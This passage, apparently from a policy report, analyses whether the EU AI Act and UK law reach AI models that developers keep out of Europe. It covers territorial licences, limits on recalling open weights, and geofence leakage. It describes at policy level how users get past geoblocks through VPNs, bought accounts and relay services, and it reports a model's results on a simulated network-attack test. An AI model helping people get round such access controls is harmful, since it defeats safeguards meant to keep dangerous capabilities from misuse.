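The United Kingdom has no comparable law, but according to Farrell, the government's AI Security Institute published its own tests of Mythos within six days. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network. CMS reported that Mythos completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, and was the first model to finish all 32.

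The EU has the more demanding law but had to wait. In the spring, CMS wrote, citing Politico, that the EU had largely been left out of discussions about Mythos and that it was unclear whether the AI Office had access. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, spent weeks petitioning Anthropic for a place in Project Glasswing, according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026). ENISA had a place by mid-June.

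For two legal reasons, European officials had to ask instead of demand. It was doubtful that Anthropic had placed Mythos on the European market, and the Commission's powers to enforce the Act's duties on model providers did not begin until 2 August 2026. For the period before that date, the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* mention only informal collaboration between providers and the AI Office's technical staff.

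CMS thought Anthropic could probably rely on the exclusion for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. That exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but CMS thought Project Glasswing probably wasn't that kind of testing. This seems generous to Anthropic, because the partners were using Mythos to find real flaws in software that people depended on, which looks more like ordinary use than like developing the model.

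ENISA's access to Mythos, which it spent weeks seeking, weakens the argument further. Anthropic supplied the model to a body in the Union for use there, and under Article 3(10) it makes no difference whether ENISA paid. Anthropic could reply that helping a public agency with security work is not a commercial activity. If that reply fails, giving ENISA access may itself have placed Mythos on the European market.

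Anthropic then released Fable 5, which CEPS describes as a guardrailed version of Mythos, to the general public. Three days later the US government ordered both models offline worldwide. Under the Commission's guidelines, Fable 5 and Mythos are one model if they came from the same pre-training run. If they did, and Fable 5 was available in Europe during those three days, Anthropic placed that model on the market, and the duties in Article 55 cover the restricted Mythos as well as Fable 5.

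On that reading, Anthropic could say in April that it had supplied nobody in Europe, but since June it has had to argue more narrowly that ENISA's access was not commercial and that Fable 5 was a separate model or never reached Europe. Anthropic has also signed the Commission's code of practice for these models. CMS reads the code as requiring signatories to complete a full systemic risk assessment two weeks before placing a model on the EU market.

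### A blocked model used against European targets

A criminal group outside Europe could use a model that its developer keeps out of Europe entirely to break into a hospital network in Lyon. CMS considered it unclear whether such an attack would bring the model within the Act.

The argument that the Act would apply starts from the output rule. The attack code is an output, and the group runs it on machines in France. The Act's stated aims include a high level of protection for health and safety, and its definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to public security. Recital 110 mentions offensive cyber capabilities. It would be odd if a company could avoid a law about such dangers by refusing to do business with the likely victims. The Court of Justice often interprets legislation in light of its purpose, so this argument deserves some weight.

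The Act's text weighs against this argument. The output rule covers systems, so even if the argument succeeded, only the duties for systems would apply, and those don't include evaluating a model for hacking ability. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the European market when its developer builds it into a system and makes that system available there, but a system withheld from Europe doesn't meet that condition. The developer could also argue that the attack was unauthorised and that it never intended the output for Europe.

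A foreign intelligence service might even fall under an express exception. Article 2(3) excludes systems not placed on the EU market if their output is used there only for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of organisation is involved. The wording does not exclude hostile states, though the drafters probably did not have them in mind.

The better reading is therefore that Article 55 does not apply to a developer that has really kept its model off the European market, no matter how much damage others do with it there. The answer changes if the exclusion is a pretence. A developer that knows thousands of Europeans are getting past its geofence and keeps accepting their payments is arguably supplying the model for use on the Union market. The Commission could then rely on the ordinary market trigger and would not need the output rule.

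### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can also keep a model to itself, for example to write code or run experiments. Under Recital 97, the model duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes. Those processes must not be essential for providing a product or service to others, and they must not affect the rights of natural persons. A company that used an unreleased model to run its European customer service would fail the first condition.

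A developer in San Francisco that uses a model only in San Francisco almost certainly has no obligations under the Act, because the articles bind those who place models on the EU market. The recital also says that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations", which on its own could mean that the most capable models get no exemption for internal use. But a recital can only help to interpret an article and cannot create a duty that the articles leave out. California's law does cover the developer's internal use if the model exceeds the state's compute threshold.

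The Commission interprets "model" broadly, so internal versions of a model that a company already sells in Europe are part of the same lifecycle as the public version, and the provider must assess their risks continuously. A developer that serves Europe would need to build an internal model from a separate pre-training run to keep it outside the Act.

Distillation could create the same kind of gap under the EU AI Act as under California's compute threshold. Slaughter and May reads the guidelines as excluding the compute of a larger in-house model from the total for a smaller model distilled from it. The smaller model could then fall below 10^25 operations while keeping many of the larger model's abilities.

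### What designation can and cannot do

The Commission can address that gap under Article 51(1)(b), which lets it classify a model as carrying systemic risk whatever its training compute, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include a model's autonomy and its use of tools. The provider's extra duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision, and the provider can first ask for a reassessment six months later.

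CMS observed that the Commission could seemingly designate a model it had never evaluated, including Mythos, but did not expect this to be productive. More fundamentally, designation settles how dangerous a model is, but not whether anyone has placed it on the European market. Article 52 does not expressly limit designation to models on the market, so the Commission might be able to designate a model that its developer had withheld. But the resulting duties fall on the provider, and a model that nobody has placed on the market has no provider in the Act's sense.

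### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on model providers. It can demand documents and information from a provider, evaluate the model, and require the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, and under Article 101 the higher amount applies. A provider that refuses the Commission access for an evaluation risks the same fine.

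For a company with $2 billion in annual revenue, 3 percent is $60 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. If Birch, an integrator, has an annual turnover of €40 million, 3 percent is €1.2 million, so the higher limit of €15 million applies, which is more than a third of its turnover. The Commission must keep fines proportionate and would be unlikely to fine Birch that much, but the smaller company faces the larger risk relative to its turnover.

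These powers are hard to use against a developer that denies being in Europe. They apply to "the provider", so a company that claims to have placed nothing on the market can also claim that the Commission has no right to question it. The Commission would have to get evidence of supply from other sources, such as European customers or integrators like Birch.

The 2026 amendments help somewhat when the developer sells other AI products in Europe. Under the new Article 75a, the AI Office can inspect business premises in the Union, order access to AI systems and require companies to keep records. It can impose periodic penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover on companies that resist. These powers cover AI systems built on a model from the same corporate group, such as a developer's own chatbot. The AI Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act,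 but those presumably include checking whether the developer has placed a supposedly withheld model on the market.

It is uncertain how firmly the Commission will use these powers. In September, Slaughter and May still discussed enforcement against model providers as a prospect and cited no cases. Models that reached the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the first cases are more likely to concern newer models. Farrell points out that even full enforcement would come only after a model's release, because the Act doesn't require official approval before a company releases a general-purpose model. Farrell proposes requiring such approval for models with systemic risk. CEPS puts more weight on expertise and wants the AI Office to be able to evaluate offensive cyber capabilities itself rather than depend on developers' reports. Neither change would require a developer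 to submit a model that it had actually kept out of Europe.

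## Licences that exclude a territory

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the licence is almost the only way to exclude a territory. Meta and Tencent have both used licences this way. Meta's exclusion for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, depends on where the user is based, while Tencent's exclusion for Hunyuan depends on where the use takes place. Tencent therefore has a much better argument under the AI Act.

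### Llama 4 excludes people and companies

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) grants "worldwide" rights to use, copy, modify and distribute the models. It incorporates by reference Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which contains the exclusion. The policy's last substantive paragraph withholds those rights for any multimodal model (one that handles images as well as text) from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. The first two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, are multimodal, so the exclusion covers both.

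The worldwide grant and the exclusion are compatible because the grant covers where a licensee may use the model, while the exclusion covers who can be a licensee. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a company based in Texas may have developers in its Paris office work with the models, but those developers may not use them for their own projects if they are domiciled in the EU. It also permits a Texan subsidiary of a German group to use the models, as long as the German parent takes no part in developing or distributing anything with them.

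The policy exempts end users of products that contain a multimodal model. In the FAQ, Meta confirms that non-EU companies may sell such products in the EU.

Meta attributed the exclusion to "regulatory uncertainties" surrounding the AI Act, according to The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama-4 models, leaves EU out in the cold*. The Decoder called the limit new, but it dates back to Llama 3.2, according to Meta's FAQ. The AI Act only partly explains the exclusion, because the clause doesn't cover text-only models, while the Act's duties for models apply whether or not a model can process images. Worries about using Europeans' photographs as training data would fit better, though that is a guess.

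If a licensee breaks the terms, Meta may end the licence, and the licensee must then delete the model. This does little against an excluded company in Munich, which never had a licence. Meta would probably have to sue it for infringing intellectual property, and whether copyright protects model weights is unsettled.

### Hunyuan excludes places

Tencent's licence for Hunyuan Image 3.0 applies everywhere except the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. The two licences can give opposite answers in the same situation:

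| Situation | Llama 4 | Hunyuan Image 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A French company uses the model at its Tokyo branch | Not licensed | Allowed |
| A Japanese company uses the model at its Paris branch | Allowed | Not licensed |
| A Japanese company sells a French customer a product containing the model | Allowed | Not licensed |
| A Japanese company publishes in France something the model generated in Tokyo | Allowed | Not licensed |

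Tencent also tries to bind later recipients of the model to the exclusion. Anyone who passes the model on must supply a copy of the licence and bind the recipient to Tencent's use policy, whose first rule forbids use outside the licensed territory. The licence treats a model distilled from Hunyuan as a derivative, so a Brazilian company that trained a smaller model to imitate Hunyuan could not offer that model in Spain. A customer who receives Hunyuan as part of a finished product is exempt from the redistribution conditions but is still bound by the territorial ban.

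The drafting creates problems for Tencent. The licence opens by stating that it does not apply in the excluded places. A Japanese licensee who takes the model to Lyon clearly breaks the contract, but someone who downloads it in Lyon could argue that no contract exists. Tencent also forbids users to display the pictures they generate in Europe, but it disclaims any rights in those pictures. It would therefore have to enforce the ban through the contract, which requires all disputes to go to courts in Hong Kong.

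Avoiding AI safety statutes can't explain Tencent's whole list of territories, because the United Kingdom has no law comparable to the AI Act.

### Llama's exception for end users undoes the exclusion

The European Commission accepts an exclusion of the EU only if it is clear and unequivocal and covers products meant for the EU market. Llama 4's clause is clear enough, but it doesn't cover such products. Meta expressly allows a company in São Paulo, for example, to build Llama 4 into a program and sell the program in Frankfurt. Under the Commission's guidelines, Meta would therefore remain the provider of the model, with whatever duties the AI Act gives providers.

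Meta may also have brought the models to Europe itself. The Decoder reported that Meta had built them into WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. If the European versions of those apps used Llama 4, Meta placed the model on the EU market through its own products, regardless of the licence.

Meta wrote the clause before the Commission published its test in July 2025, and the consequences have been modest so far. If Llama 4 reached the European market before 2 August 2025, Meta has until 2 August 2027 to comply.

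The clause restricts the Europeans best placed to test Llama 4, while European consumers can use it freely. A hospital in Hamburg may buy an American product that contains the model, but it may not download the weights to check how the model behaves. Nor may a safety researcher domiciled in Belgium who works independently. Meta invites researchers and public bodies to ask for permission and decides case by case.

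Tencent's wording is much more likely to meet the Commission's test because it excludes use, distribution and outputs in the EU, including when the model is part of a product. If a Brazilian company built a product on Tencent's Hunyuan image generator and sold it in Germany, that company would probably become the provider in Tencent's place, assuming the Commission counts the image generator as a general-purpose model.

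### Weights that Europeans can still download

Tencent's harder problem is that people in Europe may be able to download the model directly. Tencent released Hunyuan-7B, a text model, in July 2025 under a Hunyuan community licence. The model's entry in the European Open Source AI Index, a database with Dutch research funding, lists the weights as available through Hugging Face and mentions no territorial limit (*Hunyuan*, 2026).

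Such a model is arguably on the European market whatever its licence terms. Under the AI Act even a free download can count as supply, and Tencent uploaded the weights to Hugging Face, which Europeans use. Hugging Face lets publishers require users to request access before downloading, so a publisher that wanted to exclude Europeans could at least ask users where they are.

The opposing argument is that the Act requires supply "for distribution or use on the Union market", and Tencent has refused permission for both. EU law on ordinary products supports this reading. Under Article 6 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, an online offer counts as made in the EU if the seller directs its activities to a member state, and a website doesn't obviously meet that test just by being accessible from one.

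No court has decided the point, and the Commission's exception for clear exclusions applies to companies that build a model into a product, not people who download it. The licence probably gives Tencent the stronger case at first. That case would weaken if thousands of European companies openly used the model and Tencent knew but did nothing.

### A territorial limit probably forfeits the open-source exemption

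Under Article 53, a provider of an open-source model does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but it still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

To qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute it. Tencent's licence, which forbids all use in the EU, hardly meets that description. Llama 4's licence, which excludes every European developer, has much the same problem. Both would probably fail anyway because Meta requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for a separate licence, and Tencent requires the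 same above 100 million.

Losing the exemption matters only if the territorial exclusion fails, since a model that is off the European market needs no exemption. If a regulator rejects the exclusion, the developer must provide the full documentation, partly because the clause it wrote to avoid the Act disqualified it from the exemption. A developer of a model with systemic risk doesn't face this trade-off because it can't use the exemption anyway.

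### Licence terms often disappear downstream

A use-territory clause can influence only people who know about it. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, examined how often programmers keep restrictive licence terms when they build models into software. They did not measure territorial clauses separately, but Llama-style clauses appear in the kind of licence they studied.

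The researchers collected records of about 1.6 million models on Hugging Face up to April 2025 and selected the 9,112 with more than 20 "likes". They then searched GitHub, a platform where programmers publish code, for Python files that named those models. They analysed the structure of the code to check that each program loaded the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. This left 136,375 software projects using 6,999 models. They used a scanning tool to identify the licences in each project and compared them with the models' licences.

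Of 362,424 links between a model and a project, 35.5 percent had conflicting licences. In 85 percent of the conflicts, the model had a licence written specifically for machine learning, often with limits on use, while the project had a permissive licence that imposed almost no conditions. Only 0.4 percent of projects using models with machine-learning licences kept a licence of that type, compared with 25.3 percent for copyleft licences, which require people to share their modifications on the same terms.

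The 35.5 percent figure depends heavily on the definition of a conflict. When Jewitt and colleagues applied the rules behind the EU's licensing tool to the same links, they found conflicts in 3.2 percent. Using the rules from an earlier study, they found conflicts in 1.1 percent. They argue that the older rules miss a common requirement in machine-learning licences that applications include the model's original terms.

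Llama 4's licence requires anyone who distributes the model, or a product containing it, to provide a copy of the terms with it. A programmer who publishes a short script that fetches the model from Hugging Face arguably distributes neither. Many of the conflicts counted may therefore not be breaches.

The 0.4 percent figure is more useful for judging whether people will see a territorial clause. Someone in Berlin who finds a program under a permissive licence has little reason to suspect that the model inside it has a territorial exclusion. They may still see the terms when downloading the weights, but to find Llama 4's exclusion they would have to read the licence, follow its reference to the use policy and read that policy to the end.

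If a model's developer has clearly excluded the EU, a small start-up that sells a program that uses the model there could take on the provider's legal duties because an earlier programmer left out the licence.

Jewitt and colleagues built a tool that could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4 percent of the conflicts between models and projects. Better labelling would help people who want to comply, but it wouldn't stop anyone from running the model.

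### Why nobody can recall published weights

A US order was able to take two Claude models offline worldwide in June 2026 because Anthropic controlled access to them. Meta has no such control over Muse Spark Open, whose weights it published on 15 October 2026. The model has 816 billion parameters, which take up about 816 gigabytes at one byte each. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that two high-end Apple desktop computers can run it.

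If Meta discovered a dangerous capability a week after publication, it could ask the four platforms that offer the weights to remove them and the companies that host the model to shut it down. This would prevent some new downloads. But existing copies would continue to work without any connection to Meta, and their owners could copy them again. A court order to delete them would bind only the people Meta had identified. Meta acknowledges in its FAQ that it can't see what people enter into a downloaded Llama model or what they get back, so it could not tell who was still using one.

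A developer also cannot repair copies of a model whose weights it has published. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before release and reports that the model met the release thresholds in the company's own safety framework. In the announcement, Meta also recommends software for training the model further. Users need that software to adapt the model to their work, but further training can also weaken safeguards. A developer that learns of such a weakness can change a hosted model's safeguards for every user at once, but if it has published the weights, it can only release a better version and hope that people switch.

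The European Commission's power to order a recall has the same limit. Meta could stop distributing the model, but no order to Meta would retrieve copies already downloaded. Tests and safeguards therefore have to come before publication, and a territorial clause can't make up for a mistake at that stage.

### Open models trail closed ones by months

Capabilities that spread through published weights are usually somewhat behind the frontier. CEPS estimated the delay at about six months, and Meta's releases offer a partial check. In October, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). It had already launched version 1.3 on 2 September and had not decided whether to publish that version's weights. It also kept another model, Muse Wonder, closed (Constantin, *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, 2026).

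So the open model was at least six weeks behind Meta's best on the day it came out. The gap may be longer, because six weeks counts only the time since a better version appeared. The figure also covers only Meta, which calls Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model. That claim doesn't rule out stronger Chinese ones. These dates are consistent with CEPS's estimate but are weak evidence for it.

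### Meta's 2026 licences

Meta appears to be moving away from the Llama exclusion. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter multimodal model distilled from its larger Muse model, under the Apache 2.0 licence (Hugging Face, 2026). This standard open-source licence grants worldwide rights, so European developers received the kind of access that Meta had denied them with Llama 4.

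Muse Spark Open has its own licence with what Meta calls "limited commercial terms". The announcement doesn't mention a territorial limit, but that is weak evidence that none exists, because Meta put the Llama exclusion in a separate policy. The list of hosting companies is stronger evidence because it includes Nebius, which has its headquarters in Amsterdam. A clause like Llama 4's would have barred Nebius from hosting the model without separate permission from Meta.

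Constantin argues that the AI Act's open-source exemption rewards companies for opening a weaker model and keeping their strongest one closed. This argument fits Muse Glimmer better than Muse Spark Open, whose limits on commercial use could disqualify it from the exemption. Muse Spark Open's training compute could also disqualify it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of text. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion of its parameters at a time, so training it on about 40 trillion tokens would take 10^25 operations, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. That is a plausible amount of training data for a model of this size.

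If Muse Spark Open is above that level and on the European market, Meta must meet the Act's systemic-risk duties for it. But other people run the model on their own machines, where Meta cannot see incidents or install fixes.

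## Blocking users by location

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse individual requests, which a company that has published the weights cannot do. But it has to infer each user's location, which determined users can disguise. European courts and the British regulator have nevertheless accepted imperfect blocks as legally sufficient. That standard is reasonable for a copyrighted diary but much harder to defend for a model that can break into hospital networks.

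### What a geofence checks

Most geofences start by checking the user's network address, a number that identifies their connection to the internet. Databases match addresses to countries, so the developer can look up a country for each request without asking the user. A virtual private network, or VPN, passes traffic through a server elsewhere, so the developer sees the server's address instead of the user's.

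Developers can add other signals, each of which errs in both directions:

| Signal | What it establishes | Whom it wrongly admits | Whom it wrongly refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | Where the traffic appears to come from | A resident using a VPN | A permitted user whose employer routes traffic through an excluded country |
| Phone number | Which country issued the number | A resident with a foreign number | A migrant who kept a number from home |
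| Payment details | The country of the bank or billing address | A resident with a foreign card | An expatriate who still banks at home |
| App store | The country of the user's store account | A resident whose account is registered abroad | A newcomer who hasn't changed the account's country |
| Identity document | Who the person is, and usually their nationality | Someone using another person's identity | A citizen of an excluded country who lives elsewhere |

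Only the network address is closely tied to a user's current location. The other signals are tied to the person or the account, so they are harder to change but less informative about location. A passport is more useful for enforcing a rule about nationality, such as the June 2026 US order on two Claude models, than a rule about territory.

Combining location checks stops more excluded users than relying on one. Early versions of ChatGPT required both a network address and a phone number in a permitted country, according to *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024). If each check stopped 90 percent of excluded users and the two failed independently, together they would stop 99 percent. In practice they often fail together, because someone who buys a ready-made account avoids every check made at registration. Bao and colleagues report that a market in approved accounts,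 phone numbers and intermediary servers appeared soon after ChatGPT's launch.

Testing a geofence from another country can also give misleading results. A regulator in London who uses a VPN to appear to be in Germany may not see what a person in Germany sees. *Where You Are Changes What You Get* (2026) compared websites over VPNs and over local connections. Of 1,157 sites reachable from all five countries in the study, 713 behaved significantly differently over a VPN in at least one country. The study compared features such as the number of scripts a page loaded, not whether a site refused service, and the choice of VPN provider may explain some of the differences. The results are still a good reason to test a geofence with people in the excluded territory.

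### How to calculate leakage

Suppose a geofence stops a share *d* of excluded users at first, and a share *s* of those it stops then finds another route. Leakage is

(1 − *d*) + *d*·*s*

The first term is the share of people the geofence never stopped, perhaps because the developer forgot to cover one of its apps, and the second is the share who were stopped but got in anyway. With *d* = 0.98 and *s* = 0.15, the terms are 0.02 and 0.147, so leakage is about 17 percent.

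A developer in this position gains little by perfecting the initial block. Raising *d* to 1 would still leave leakage at 15 percent, whereas halving *s* would cut it to about 9 percent. Halving *s* is harder because it depends on what other people do. A single relay service can raise *s* for thousands of users who could not have got round the block themselves. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a commercial market in such access.

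The average also hides who gets through. Take 1,000 excluded users, of whom 990 are casual and 10 belong to a well-funded hacking group. The geofence stops 98 percent of both at first. Of the casual users it stops, 14 percent find another route, while everyone in the hacking group does. Overall leakage is still about 17 percent. But if the ten hackers account for 90 percent of the harm that the excluded users could do, the calculation by harm is

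0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.157 ≈ 0.92

In this invented example, the geofence blocks 83 percent of the people but removes only 8 percent of the danger. A real hacking group might fail sometimes or find the model no better than what it already had. Even so, a geofence would block a larger share of the people than of the danger, because those with the strongest reasons to misuse a model also have the strongest reasons to keep trying.

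### Scientists in countries without ChatGPT

The best-known evidence on leakage concerns ChatGPT in 2022 and 2023. OpenAI did not offer it in several places, including China, Russia and Iran, and Bao and colleagues studied whether scientists there used it less.

The researchers collected about 340,000 preprints, papers posted online before peer review, dating from 2019 to March 2024. They took abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a classifier to distinguish the two versions by their vocabulary, since ChatGPT at the time overused certain words, such as "delve". The classifier wrongly flagged between 2 and 4.5 percent of preprints from before ChatGPT's release, with no sign of a bias that would inflate estimated use in the countries without access.

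By August 2023 the classifier flagged about 22.3 percent of preprints from China and 11.1 percent of those from countries with legal access. In biology and medicine, authors without legal access were 7.9 percentage points more likely to show signs of using ChatGPT over the whole period after its release, after adjusting for subject and month. The gap was 2.2 points on a server that covers computing, physics and related fields. Legal Chinese chatbots probably can't explain this, because the gap appeared before Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to the public at the end of August 2023.

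In the first ten weeks, however, there was no statistically significant difference between the two groups of countries. ChatGPT was then the only major chatbot available to the public, so this is the period when it is clearest which tool people were using. But the result is weak evidence about the block, because use was probably still so low everywhere that even an effective block would have been hard to detect.

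These figures don't give a leakage rate, which depends on how many Chinese scientists would have used ChatGPT if OpenAI had allowed it. If 25 percent would have, then use of 22.3 percent means that nearly nine in ten of them got through, but if 60 percent would have, fewer than four in ten did. Bao and colleagues tried to narrow this down by comparing only Asian countries where English isn't an official language, since scientists there should have a similar need for help with English. Use was again 2.2 points higher where ChatGPT was unavailable. This makes a large unmet demand less likely, although more than 80 percent of the preprints from countries without access came from China, so the comparison is largely between China and its neighbours.

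 The block plainly didn't keep ChatGPT out of Chinese science, even though no precise leakage rate follows from the data.

Polishing an abstract also requires little access, since it takes a few minutes and one working account can serve a whole laboratory. Bao and colleagues add that scientists may be better than other workers at getting round restrictions, or more motivated to do so. Professional hackers often have the same skill and motivation, so the study is less informative about the general public but not necessarily about dangerous users.

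### Italy's ban and later evidence from programmers

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on privacy grounds from the end of March until 28 April 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 users of the programming platform GitHub in Italy, Austria and France before and after the block began. Among users in Italy who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing software on a given day fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. Google searches about VPNs and use of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, both rose in Italy.

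The drop was small in absolute terms. These users released software on only about 2.4 percent of days, so halving that figure means a fall of 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity on GitHub didn't change significantly.

Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison. It found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced programmers, while less experienced ones became about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two business days of the ban. The new paper calls the evidence on circumvention "tentative". *Beyond Code* (2025), a separate study of the same ban, estimated an immediate 8.7 percent fall in productivity and also found more searches for VPNs.

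Italian productivity is a poor way to measure how many people lost access, because the estimates disagree even about the direction of the effect. Programmers could also switch to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that the ban didn't affect. The searches are more relevant to leakage, but they cover all internet users, and someone who searches for a VPN may not use it to reach ChatGPT. The Italian evidence shows that people start looking for another route within days, but it doesn't provide a value for *s*.

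A newer study suggests that blocks have some effect. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) applied a classifier to 80 million contributions by 200,000 GitHub developers. It estimated that by December 2024, AI wrote 30.1 percent of Python functions from contributors in the United States, 24.3 percent in Germany, 21.6 percent in India, 15.4 percent in Russia and 11.7 percent in China.

The Chinese figure is about two-fifths of the American one, the reverse of the pattern in preprints. It may overstate access to American models, since Chinese programmers had legal domestic alternatives by then. Perhaps a geofence hinders a programmer who needs a model all day more than a scientist who needs it once a month. Differences in income, employers' rules and who uses GitHub could produce the same pattern, and the study wasn't designed to separate these explanations. Both studies found substantial use in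 countries that the leading American companies excluded.

### When European courts accept a leaky block

European law doesn't require a geofence to be perfect. In *Anne Frank Fonds v Anne Frank Stichting* (2026), the Court of Justice of the EU considered a scholarly edition of Anne Frank's manuscripts on a Belgian association's website. Copyright in parts of the manuscripts lasts until 2037 in the Netherlands but has expired in Belgium and many other countries. The site blocked Dutch IP addresses and required other visitors to click a box declaring that they were in a country where the copyright had expired.

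The copyright holder, a Swiss-based fund, argued that Dutch readers could use a VPN, so the association was publishing the work in the Netherlands without permission. The court rejected the argument in July 2026. It held that someone who publishes such a work must use "effective" technical measures to exclude the country where it is protected, and that a geofence is effective if it is "state of the art". Readers who get around such a geofence are not part of the public that the publisher addressed. The court left the Dutch Supreme Court to decide whether this geofence met the standard.

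The court held that the possibility of circumvention can't "in itself and in all circumstances" make a geofence inadequate, but that judges should consider how easily people can get round a measure, what it costs and what the alternatives are. The result might therefore be different in a country where nearly everyone used a VPN. If a geofence is ineffective, the publisher, not the VPN company, is responsible for the unlawful publication.

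The court was much less tolerant of the declaration, which it did not consider effective because it depended entirely on the visitor's honesty. By the same reasoning, a hosted model's terms of service would not be an effective measure on their own, however clearly they excluded a country. The European Commission, by contrast, lets a model's developer rely on a clear statement when another company builds the model into a product. A developer may therefore be able to exclude such companies with just a good clause, but need a working geofence to exclude individual users.

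The CJEU had used a similar standard in *Google v CNIL* (2019). France's data protection authority, the CNIL, had fined Google €100,000 for refusing to remove certain search results about people from every version of its search engine. Google had removed them only from its European versions, so someone in Paris could still find them on google.com. It then offered to block them for users whose IP addresses appeared to be in the affected person's country, but the CNIL considered that insufficient too.

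The court held that EU law required Google to remove the results in all member states, but not worldwide. Google also had to take measures that prevented, or at least "seriously" discouraged, users in those states from reaching the results. EU law did not forbid a worldwide order, so national authorities could still impose one after weighing privacy against freedom of information.

Both judgments hold the company responsible for the people it never tried to stop (1 − *d* in the leakage formula), but mostly excuse it for those who got past a serious attempt to stop them (*d*·*s*).

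### Whether the reasoning extends to dangerous capabilities

A developer could use *Anne Frank Fonds* to argue that it has not placed a model on the European market, and on this point the reasoning probably does carry over. The AI Act's trigger is supply for distribution or use in the EU, and the copyright case also depended on whether someone had made a work available in a territory. If a state-of-the-art geofence shows that a publisher didn't mean to reach Dutch readers, it should also show that a developer didn't mean to supply a German who used a VPN. Otherwise any company with a website could fall under every country's law.

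The court accepted a check of network addresses as an adequate geofence and declined to require a password login, because stricter measures would have harmed Belgians and others who were entitled to read the manuscripts freely. Wolters Kluwer's *State-of-the-Art Geo-Blocking is Good Enough, Even if VPNs Enable Circumvention* emphasises how much weight the judgment gives to the public domain, the body of works that copyright no longer protects. Nobody has a comparable right to use a company's frontier model. The company's customers usually have accounts and payment details already, so checking those as well as network addresses would burden permitted users very little.

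The court judges a measure's effectiveness against its objective, and the objective is different here too. A few hundred Dutch readers with VPNs do the copyright holder little damage, and the damage grows roughly with their number. With a dangerous capability, one user who gets past the block could cause most of the harm. Under the same proportionality test, a simple geofence was enough for the diary, but a model that finds and exploits software flaws could need phone, payment and identity checks.

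The standard may also rise as companies adopt better methods. Anthropic already asks some customers for a photo ID and a selfie. If other leading developers do the same, a company that checks only network addresses will struggle to describe its geofence as state of the art.

Extra checks can also count against a developer. A company that sees a Singapore network address but sends its invoices to Munich has evidence that its customer is German. If it keeps accepting payment, it can't plausibly claim that the customer deceived it by using a VPN.

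### How Ofcom treats websites that block British users

Ofcom, the United Kingdom's online safety regulator, has had to assess geofences in practice. The Online Safety Act covers foreign services with links to the UK, such as a significant number of British users. It can also cover services that people in the UK can use and that pose a material risk of significant harm to them.

Some services would rather exclude British users than protect them, which Ofcom's *Protecting people in the UK from illegal online content* (2025) calls "their choice". Ofcom checks whether a service maintains its block consistently and whether it encourages people to get round it, for example by linking to a VPN. Ofcom also considers the block when deciding whether further enforcement would make people safer. It has closed cases against several file-sharing services after they blocked British users.

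Ofcom's first investigation under the Act shows how long it can take to get a geofence that works. It concerned a suicide discussion forum, run from the United States, that the charity Molly Rose Foundation has linked to more than 130 deaths in the UK. The forum blocked UK IP addresses on 1 July 2025, but its landing page promoted ways around the block until Ofcom intervened. In November, the charity Samaritans gave Ofcom evidence that people in the UK could still reach the forum, and the regulator made the investigation a priority again (Ofcom, 2025).

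In May 2026 Ofcom fined the provider £950,000. One remaining problem was that registered British users could still log in without a VPN. The forum then blocked those logins, and in July Ofcom's *Online suicide forum investigation and review of enforcement powers* (2026) reported that the "vast majority" of British users without a VPN could no longer get in. A very small number of registered users still could, for technical reasons that didn't seem to be the provider's fault. The provider had not paid the fine.

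The improved geofence also meant Ofcom could no longer use its strongest remaining power, which was to ask a court to order internet companies to block the site. A court can do this only if the provider is still breaking the law, and Ofcom could find no further step the forum could take without affecting users in other countries. Ofcom considered asking for an order that would take effect if the forum dropped its geofence, but the Act doesn't provide for one. British users with a VPN can therefore still reach the illegal material, and Ofcom has no further legal means of protecting them.

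Ofcom has turned to measures that don't depend on the forum's cooperation. Major search engines have removed links to it, and Ofcom has told British internet companies that they may include suicide material in their content filters. These steps make vulnerable people less likely to find the site. Similar steps would do much less to stop a hacking group that already knows which AI model it wants.

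### Grok and the location of the victim

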